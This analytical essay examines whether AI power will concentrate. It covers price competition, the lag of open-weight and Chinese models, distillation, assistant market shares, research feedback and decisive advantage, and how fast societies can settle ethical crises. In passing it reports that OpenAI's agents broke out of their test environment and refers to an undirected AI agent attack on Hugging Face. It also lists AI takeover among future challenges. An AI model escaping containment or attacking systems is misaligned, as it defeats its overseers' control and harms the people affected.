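Companies that sell similar products tend to compete on price. Korinek and Vipra report that between March 2023 and November 2024 OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of GPT-4 output by 92 per cent. They used a ranking based on people's choices between two anonymous answers to show how similar the leading models were. If one model's rating exceeds another's by Δ points, the probability that users prefer its answer is

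P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

In November 2024, the top two models were 37 points apart, so users would have preferred the higher-scoring one only about 55 per cent of the time. Many observers thought developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

Cheap models are good for customers, but they don't reliably indicate lasting competition. A company that charges only what an answer costs to produce never recovers the cost of training its model. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with digital platforms in the early 2000s. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, until the losses became unsustainable and one or a few survivors began to charge monopoly prices. What happened to Inflection suggests that some of this has already occurred in AI.

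Customers can resist a single dominant tool by using more than one supplier. A business that sends routine work to a cheap model and difficult work to an expensive one can move its spending when a better offer appears. Some services also sell access to several developers' models for a single fee. Consumers may also be using several suppliers. ChatGPT's web visits rose slightly, from 5.7 billion in January 2026 to 5.9 billion in September, even as competitors grew and its share fell over the year. However, visit counts don't measure how many people use more than one assistant.

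### Open-weight models and distillation

An open-weight model that is nearly as good as the best makes its users much less dependent on the leader. Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six under a stricter test that required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher.

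The true gap may well be larger. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers optimise for the public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their most capable models. Some analysts comparing results on private tests concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a shorter gap of 3.4 months for June, based on another index where the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, equal to an OpenAI model 3.4 months older. The best closed model by then scored 60.

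These figures all measure how long ago the leading models reached the level that open-weight models have reached now. The argument depends on how long open-weight models will take to reach the leading models' present level. The two lags are equal only if both sides keep improving at the same pace. If open-weight models slow down, they will take longer than the measured gap.

Vincent and colleagues doubt that open models would spread power widely, even with a short lag, because people need capital to profit from them. A company with thousands of chips can do far more with a free model than a school that has none. This objection is reasonable about wealth but weaker about exclusion, since the developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off the school's access to it.

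Followers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. This saves them part of the development cost that is supposed to protect the leader. Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot credits original architectural changes for the improvement in its Kimi K3 model. Outsiders cannot easily determine how much of the progress came from copying, and Anthropic and Moonshot both have a commercial interest in the answer.

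Distillation works only if followers can obtain the outputs of the leaders' models. If companies kept their strongest models for internal use, as some of their employees reportedly want, followers could distill only weaker ones. The leaders' fixed-cost advantage would then be greater than it has been so far.

### Whether the Chinese lag is growing

Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, so American measures against them affect users in every country. The outlook for Chinese AI changed quickly in 2026. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese advances had put American companies under more pressure. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* was warning of a Chinese lag of up to nine months.

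Two measures prompted the warning. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power (roughly that of 750 Nvidia H100 chips or more) to companies headquartered in China. Anthropic and OpenAI have also strengthened their defences against distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the defences have an effect sooner because they hinder the later training that improves an existing model, while the chip rule hinders the large pre-training runs needed for a new flagship.

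Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and the new rule could postpone the model until 2027, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' report. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Both companies have alternatives. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that it says matches much larger ones, and Moonshot has reportedly turned to distilling models from Google and Meta. Some Chinese developers are also moving to Huawei's chips, although Chinese manufacturers cannot yet supply enough for training. Chan expects China's industry to fall further behind the leading American models in the near term but to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

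The nine-month figure is a conditional forecast. Tom's Hardware started from an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and reasoned that further obstacles to distillation could widen the gap to nine. It does not name anyone who calculated the new figure. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, published at about the same time, put the best Chinese models six and a half months behind, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power.

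A nine-month lag would give American companies as a group a longer lead over Chinese competitors and users of open-weight models, but it would not put any one American company ahead of the others. On one index in late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models with scores between those two.

### What people use

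The most capable model is not necessarily the most used. The best public estimates of use come from Similarweb, a web analytics company that does not sell an AI assistant. Infobae reports Similarweb's figures for visits through a web browser. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports an estimate by Graphite, a marketing agency, that used Similarweb data to cover both websites and mobile apps and gave ChatGPT 81.4% of AI assistant traffic.

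| Assistant | Web visits, October 2025 | Web visits, September 2026 | Web and app visits, July to September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 71.8% | 56.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini | 13.6% | 25.0% | 5% |
| Claude | 2.3% | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| All others | 12.3% | 9.0% | 6.8% |

A common measure of concentration, 1 divided by the sum of companies' squared market shares, gives the number of equal-sized companies that would make a market equally concentrated. Measured by web visits, this number rose from just under 2 in October 2025 to about 2.6 in September 2026. With apps included, it was about 1.5. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) also reports Graphite's estimate of 61.35 billion ChatGPT sessions in September, about ten times the number of web visits. If both figures are right, most people use ChatGPT through the app, and the web data greatly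 understate its position.

Other measures produce different results again. In June, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported that ChatGPT had lost its majority. Its share never fell that low in the Similarweb web figures, where it was 53.7 per cent in April and then recovered. The figures in the table also leave out businesses that build a developer's model into their own software, and copies of open-weight models that people run themselves. They are much stronger evidence of the public's habits than of who does the most valuable work.

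People do not switch assistants whenever a better model appears. In early September, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index of AI models, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's ChatGPT still had several times as many visits as Anthropic's Claude. Habit and distribution can therefore make a tool dominant even if it is not the best available.

### A small group of similar companies

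The evidence suggests that a few similar companies share the frontier. Competition is wider among models several months older, while ChatGPT has a large lead among consumers. No company has recently held a technical lead large enough or long enough to ignore the others. The case for a future monopoly depends on training costs outgrowing revenue, or on research feedback turning a small lead into a large one.

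A small group of leading companies weakens the argument that one company could overpower everyone else, because its closest competitors would have nearly the same tool. The argument about privileged access still holds, since competitors can withhold the same capabilities at the same time, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their full cyber capabilities. A customer whom one of them refuses may find that the other has a similar rule.

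A government can also control a handful of companies more easily than hundreds. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, argue that an autocratic government could abuse concentrated power even if the companies behave responsibly. In June 2026 the American government, though not an autocracy, needed to deal with only two companies to restrict Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

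Competition within the group gives customers some protection, mainly through lower prices and the option to switch. It does little for workers who lose bargaining power because several cheap tools can do their jobs. It can also make the tools less safe. Korinek and Vipra warned in their 2023 draft that companies competing for the whole market might release unsafe models too quickly.

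## Whether a small lead could grow into dominance

Some writers expect the close race between the leading AI companies to end once AI systems do most AI research. A company a few months ahead would then have better automated researchers as well as a better product, so its lead might grow. But even a large technical lead would matter to the wider argument only if it gave the company power over everyone else, and there are some historical reasons to doubt that it would.

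### Decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage". An actor has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from this definition. An actor with a decisive advantage could override all its rivals combined, so a company that could defeat any one competitor would not have it if an alliance of competitors could still stop the company. An actor could also have a decisive advantage and never use it.

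Bostrom thought that whether a small lead grew into dominance would depend on how long AI took to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with the gap between the leading projects. If the transition took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before the next one began. If it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time, and a lead of a few months would hardly matter.

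### How research feedback works

Research feedback happens when AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Suppose a company has a model that can write code for experiments. Its researchers use the model to test more ideas each week, and some of those ideas let them get more capability from the same chips. The company uses those ideas to train its next model. That model writes better code and perhaps suggests research ideas, so the next round of research may go faster.

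However, researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each round also starts with harder problems. Positive feedback alone therefore does not guarantee acceleration, and Forethought treats the conditions for acceleration as a separate question. In established industries from agriculture to semiconductors, harder problems have outweighed better tools. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that steady progress in those industries has required ever more research effort.

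AI can also improve the hardware it runs on. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish feedback through software from feedback through chip design and production. A company can improve software inside its own data centres, but making chips requires factories and suppliers, usually in several countries. Feedback through software is therefore most likely to favour a single company.

Cunningham and colleagues add a slower loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more computing power. This loop rewards a company for selling its best model, because keeping the model for its own research means giving up some of that revenue.

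### A four-month lead under different growth rates

A simple equation shows how the result depends on the strength of the feedback:

dA/dt = k × A^(1+b)

Here A is capability, t is time in years, and dA/dt is how fast capability grows. The constant k sets the general pace. The number b measures whether progress makes further progress easier or harder, after accounting for both better tools and harder problems. If b is zero, capability grows by the same percentage every year. As capability increases, that percentage rises if b is positive and falls if b is negative.

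The table shows the leader's capability divided by the follower's when the leader is four months ahead, about the average lag of open-weight models.

| Strength of feedback | Ratio at the start | Ratio later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b = 0, capability doubling every four months | 2 | 2 at every later date |
| b = 1, k = 1, leader starts at 1 | 1.33 | 1.67 after half a year, 4.33 after 0.9 years |
| b = −1, k = 1, leader starts at 1 | 1.5 | 1.09 after three years |

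The follower stays four months behind in every row. The rows differ in how much the leader achieved in its most recent four months compared with everything it had achieved before. When b is 1, the leader's capability after t years is 1/(1 − t) and the follower's is 1/(4/3 − t), so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 1 + (1/3)/(1 − t). After one year, the leader's capability would be infinite and the follower's would be 3. No real system can become infinitely capable, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

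The illustration assumes unlimited computing power, so neither company waits for chips or electricity. It also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, although real followers distill leaders' models, hire their staff and read their papers. If such learning cut the lag to one month, the ratio after 0.9 years would be 1.83 instead of 4.33. Finally, the illustration assumes that the leader never slows down, but Anthropic's chief executive has urged the whole industry to slow down.

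Both companies in the example also have the same k. Suppose instead that b is 1 and the follower's k is 50 per cent higher, perhaps because it owns more chips. The follower then catches the leader after eight months and pulls ahead. Strong feedback magnifies any advantage a company has, and a head start may not be the most important one.

"Twice as capable" has no agreed meaning, either. Cunningham and colleagues work mainly with algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of performance. By one measure, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, but that does not mean AI companies became 700 times more powerful.

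### Estimates of the feedback's strength

The case for strong feedback comes largely from Tom Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. A software intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress that comes from better algorithms and data, without more chips. One objection is that experiments and training runs take time, however clever the researcher is. Eth and Davidson replied that better algorithms have made both more efficient in the past, so companies might keep shortening them.

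Five months later, in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. A four-month lag during that year would on average equal more than one year of progress at recent rates in the first case, and more than three years in the second.

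These estimates depend on how much full automation would speed up research at the start, how quickly new ideas would become harder to find, how far software is from its ultimate limits, and how much efficiency a company loses when many AI researchers work in parallel. Nobody has yet fully automated AI research, so any figure for the initial speed-up is a guess.

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. By self-sustaining acceleration they mean that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. In the growth equation, this requires b to be above zero. Their condition is a product of three numbers:

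(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

The return to research is estimated at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The effect of efficiency on capability is estimated at about 6.5, based on the relation between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the product of these two numbers and the effect of capability on research effort to exceed 1, a model one point better on the index would have to increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

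To see how close companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. Anthropic engineers had reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which makes the whole product a little under 0.6. They think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain, which would make the true figure lower.

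But an average over 16 points may hide a recent increase, and they think each extra point now adds more than it used to. They also have little confidence in the numbers. In a note for METR (2026), two of them called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Feedback can cross the threshold and then fall back below it. Suppose a training run has two stages that take equal time, and AI speeds up only one of them. Even if that stage became instantaneous, the run would still take half as long as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Many researchers think agents currently reach only the low-hanging fruit. The company with the first such robot gets a head start, but loses much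 of it when competitors send similar robots to the same trees.

### Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which humans still supervised. The company had found no sustained doubling of its pace.

METR then published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It found that the company's scores on its own version of the capabilities index had grown nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before (1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*,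 METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's very uncertain estimate that AI use accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

The two findings are in tension, but they conflict less than they appear to. METR's interval includes values well below 2, and its data included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's technical reports on two recent models had put the acceleration at no less than 1.5 and then at about 1.7. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for research feedback, usually in its strongest form.)

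According to Infobae, METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the improvement in real work, because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. It saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

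Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this was because the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If he is right about their value, Anthropic has an advantage that competitors cannot copy from its published work, at least until they make the same discoveries or hire the people who did.

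A doubled pace would not show that the feedback sustains itself. For that, the acceleration would have to continue without the large increases in computing power that companies have been giving their AI assistants. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller effect than at Anthropic. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It warned that, because of bottlenecks, overall progress would probably lag behind measures such as the number of experiments. In November, a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) described how unevenly the company's agents performed.

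According to a Russian news account, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. They succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor a training run, but in only 25 per cent of attempts to write code for running and serving models. Staff said that most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came from people.

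OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team, or 30 per cent of its computing power. If those answers are roughly right, a research group without such agents would need many more people to keep up, though staff may be poor judges of what they would lose. On OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, progress since August 2025 was 16.4 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 17 per cent higher, which is far from a doubling, though the two indices differ slightly.

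In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI and Google data to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark-based forecasts predict, and that the gap is widening. Mowshowitz takes the opposite view, writing that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

Naam uses little data from Anthropic, and METR's estimate depends on the kind of easily checked task that Naam distrusts, so neither refutes the other. Research feedback could be strong in software and mathematics, where a computer can verify the answer, and weak in messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would give the leader a large advantage in finding software flaws but perhaps little in running an economy or governing a country. Kinniment, Shetty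 and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

So far, research feedback has not separated the leading companies' public models. In November, Mowshowitz reported that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch index and was three points behind it on the Artificial Analysis index, with Google's Gemini 4 Neon another point behind. If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace, it ought to have gained on OpenAI over the year, although some of that gain may be in models it has not released. If all the leading companies had doubled their pace, the gaps between them in months would be unchanged. But a four-month lag would now represent as much progress as an eight-month lag did a year earlier, which matters a great deal to anyone outside the group.

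### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those four years the United States alone had the most destructive weapon ever made, a longer and clearer lead than any AI company has had, yet it did not control the world. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and tightened its hold on Eastern Europe. When it blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States responded with an airlift.

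The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it appeared. In mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 bombs and few aircraft that could deliver them, while the Soviet army was in a position to overrun much of Western Europe. The monopoly also did not stop the Soviet Union from catching up. Soviet spies had obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it.

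American leaders never tried to use the bomb to conquer the Soviet Union, so the case cannot show what a government with a larger arsenal and fewer scruples would have achieved in the same four years. It is good evidence that technical superiority does not automatically bring control, but weaker evidence that someone determined to gain control through that superiority could never do so.

People who expect more from an AI lead reply that a bomb can only threaten or destroy, while a general-purpose AI tool can design weapons, find flaws in an enemy's software, plan a campaign and help build a better tool. They also expect secrets to be easier to keep. Many scientists and engineers on the American bomb project knew parts of its design, whereas a company with fully automated research might need to trust very few people. But it would have to trust its AI agents instead, and OpenAI's agents broke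 out of their test environment in July 2026.

### Why spreading a technology may matter more than inventing it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gained the most power from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through their whole economy, even if they did not invent it or lead its most advanced industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power as its manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the 1980s, Japan led in important branches of electronics but did not overtake the United States, where businesses made wider use of computers.

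Ding attributes these differences largely to education and training. Spreading a technology requires many competent engineers who can adapt it to ordinary businesses, and a few brilliant inventors cannot replace them. If the same is true of AI, a company or country that keeps its best model to itself gives up much of the benefit, and a follower with a slightly worse model in every factory and office might gain more.

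AI has been slow to affect most businesses' results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

AI may, however, spread faster than machine tools or computers did, because it is software and capable agents could do some of the work of adapting it to each business. Ding's examples unfolded over decades, so they cannot show how quickly AI might spread.

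A stronger reply is that Ding's theory is about national economic power, and some uses of a lead do not require a prosperous economy. A group with exclusive cyber capabilities could attack its rivals' infrastructure, or help to seize its own government, before the average firm had found a use for AI. The theory therefore seriously challenges the expectation that a technical lead will quickly bring economic dominance, but it is much less reassuring about the use of force.

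### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In his essay on outgrowing the world, Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. The growth equation applies here too, with economic output in place of capability. If larger economies can use AI to grow faster than smaller ones, b is positive and an early lead grows.

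A country that produces a quarter of the world's output keeps that share if it grows at the same rate as the rest of the world. The table shows how long such a country would take to gain a larger share if the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent a year.

| The leading country's growth | Time to reach half of world output | Time to reach nine tenths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 per cent a year | About 7 years | About 22 years |
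| 100 per cent a year | About 20 months | About 5 years |

No large, rich economy has sustained growth of even 20 per cent a year in peacetime, so the growth rates in both rows depend on AI transforming physical production as well as office work. The country would have to build factories, power stations and perhaps robots at an extraordinary rate. It would also have to keep other countries from using similar AI systems for years, but followers in AI have so far been months behind. Trade makes this harder, because a booming economy buys from its neighbours and sells its technology to them. The argument is strongest if growth becomes so rapid that the leader pulls far ahead before anyone can copy its methods.

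Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* sets aside whether other countries would intervene militarily, and Davidson calls his conclusions tentative. A country about to lose all influence would have a motive to intervene, and it might not need force, because American AI companies depend on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. Some people who find the argument persuasive think even a small country could outgrow the rest with a large enough head start, but only if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

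Even half of world output would not give the leader a decisive advantage, because the other countries together would still produce as much. In the late 1940s the United States made roughly half of the world's manufactured goods and had the only atomic bombs, yet it could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. Davidson's route to domination would therefore require a share closer to the nine tenths in the table, and the rest of the world would have to fail to respond for at least five years.

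## Whether ethical crises could arrive faster than societies can settle them

Even if no company or country gains a decisive advantage, AI could change people's lives faster than laws and moral norms adjust. The argument's fourth premise, that harms spread faster than societies correct them, depends on that difference in speed. Earlier technologies also forced moral norms to change, mostly over decades, and philosophers have studied several of those changes closely.

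### How technology unsettles moral norms

People usually judge a new technology by the norms they already have. Tsjalling Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, points out that the technology may weaken those norms. Philosophers call this process technomoral change, and the contraceptive pill is a simple example. The risk of pregnancy had been part of the case against sex outside marriage, so anyone who judged the pill by the sexual morality of 1960 was relying on norms that the pill helped to change.

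The pill gave people a new choice, while other technologies move duties from one person to another. The essay *The Need for Technomoral Resilience* predicts that care robots will redistribute responsibilities among the people who look after a patient and leave them unsure of their roles and of what good care means. Sometimes people can no longer get a clear answer from a familiar concept. Scharp and his co-authors distinguish gaps, where people have no concept for a new situation, from overlaps, where more than one concept seems to fit.

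John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra surveyed these mechanisms in 2023 and grouped them by whether a technology changes people's decisions, their relationships or their perception of a situation. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to their survey, argues that technologies often affect morality through concepts, with brain death as an example.

From the 1950s, mechanical ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. By the usual test of heartbeat and breathing, such a patient was alive. When Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in December 1967, it became urgent to decide whether that test was right, because a surgeon who took a living patient's heart would be killing one person to save another. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed a brain-based definition of death, and an American model law followed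 in 1981. In Japan, prosecutors investigated the surgeon who had performed the country's first heart transplant, and parliament did not legalize transplants from brain-dead donors until 1997.

In *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty*, Philip Nickel (2020) uses ventilators and transplants to analyse what the historian Robert Baker called moral disruption, in which a technology undermines established norms without clearly leading to new ones. Nickel compares two views of the resulting uncertainty. On one view, it always does harm, because people who do not know their obligations cannot reliably meet them. On the other, it does no harm if the innovation turns out for the best, or if people are uncertain because they are deliberating well.

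### What makes a conflict a crisis

This kind of uncertainty becomes an ethical crisis when there is no time to settle it, as with brain death. In 1968 a surgeon with a possible donor had at most a few days to decide, and the patient's family could not wait thirteen years for a model law. Nickel's more forgiving view may be right about the eventual outcome, but it gave no guidance to people who had to act before then.

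The WannaCry attack of May 2017 does not qualify as an ethical crisis. It locked computers across Britain's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million, according to *A polycrisis threat model for AI* by the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025). But nobody seriously defended the attackers, and criminal law already prohibited what they did. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, and the hospitals knew they should install it but had not yet done so everywhere.

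Moral disagreement can also go on for centuries without becoming a crisis. People disagree deeply about capital punishment, but in each case a court decides what happens to the prisoner, under a law that voters can change. Here, settling a conflict means reaching a decision that most people accept as binding, even if many of them think it is wrong.

AI has produced at least two possible ethical crises. The first is over who is responsible for what AI agents do. Under existing law, it is not clear how to divide the blame for something like the Hugging Face attack, which no human directed. The second is over the moral status of AI systems. Companies may already be harming enormous numbers of them if some can suffer, but laws to protect them would restrict people for no reason if none can. There is no agreed test for whether AI systems can suffer, so nobody knows whether this crisis has begun.

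### A century of change in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, makes the most detailed case that such problems will come faster. It argues that AI could bring about, in less than ten years, technological progress that would take a hundred years at recent rates.

They start with how much research people and machines do. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimated in early 2025 that AI research effort was growing 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold and the computing power for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. AI did little of the world's research at the time, so this hardly affected the total. They expect AI to do as much research as people within two decades, and perhaps much sooner. The total would then grow at close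 to the AI rate.

More research does not bring proportionally more technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. Doubling research effort raises the growth rate by only about 68 per cent, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The negative exponent on A means progress becomes harder as technology advances. With these values, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. In the conservative scenario, where training runs stop growing and research feedback fails to sustain itself, research effort grows ten-million-fold.

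The large margin matters because thinking is only part of research. Drug trials take time, and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fields such as mathematics and computer science depend less on experiments, and that AI would design better experiments in the others. But they also report a less favourable model, in which each extra researcher adds much less than the one before. The ten-million-fold increase then speeds up technology only slightly more than tenfold, even before allowing for problems getting harder. They concede that in that model their case is no longer clear.

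Measurements so far fall well short of a tenfold speed-up. The near doubling that METR found at Anthropic was in AI capability alone, and is little evidence of a speed-up in medicine or energy. The premise about correction requires a much smaller speed-up, though, because even a doubling could put societies behind if they were only just keeping up.

For ethical crises to arrive faster, new technology must also raise problems that people have to settle. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important of these problems grand challenges. They count a development as a grand challenge if handling it well rather than badly changes the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference in value between human extinction and the best achievable civilization. They list AI takeover, new weapons of mass destruction, concentrated power, the entrenchment of one group's values, the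 treatment of AI agents and digital minds, claims to resources in space, competition that rewards recklessness, damage to public reasoning, the sharing of new wealth, and problems nobody has yet imagined.

The test for a grand challenge differs from the test for an ethical crisis, since a new weapon is a grand challenge even if everyone agrees that nobody should use it. Digital minds and claims to space fit the definition of an ethical crisis better, because people do not know what a fair rule would be and early decisions could be hard to reverse.

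MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument depends on people and institutions failing to keep pace with technology, because if everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. They imagine the technology of 1925 to 2025 arriving within ten years, so the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. In a second version, technology keeps its historical pace, but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020 the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because its rules require at least 15 days' public notice.

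They do not claim that faster progress would be worse overall. A cure that arrives fifty years early saves people who would have died of the disease in the meantime.

### Too early to judge, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can easily change it but does not know what harm it will do. Collingridge recalled that an early royal commission on motor cars thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

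A correction comes in time only if

time to see the harm + time to respond < time until people depend on the technology

Suppose a harm becomes visible after four years, a law takes another five, and change becomes very difficult after 15. The law arrives with six years to spare. If the technology spreads three times as fast, the harm might be visible after 16 months and change might become very difficult after five years. People see the harm sooner, but the law still takes five years, so it arrives 16 months late.

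Privileged access makes the dilemma worse in one way, because only the holder has the first evidence of harm. Nobody outside OpenAI, for instance, could have acted on the early warning signs of the Hugging Face attack. But a restricted release can also give society time, as Project Glasswing did for software maintainers.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people could still change after discovering a mistake, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. By that standard, a model that its developer can withdraw is a better choice than an open-weight one, although whoever controls the developer can also withdraw it.

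### How long the European Union took

The EU's AI Act is the largest attempt so far to use law to settle questions about AI in advance. It bans some uses, regulates "high-risk" ones such as recruitment and policing, and places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models.

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The European Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | |
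| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| The Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| High-risk duties begin for uses such as recruitment | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| High-risk duties begin for AI inside regulated products | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027. The EU postponed them by 16 and 12 months respectively, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

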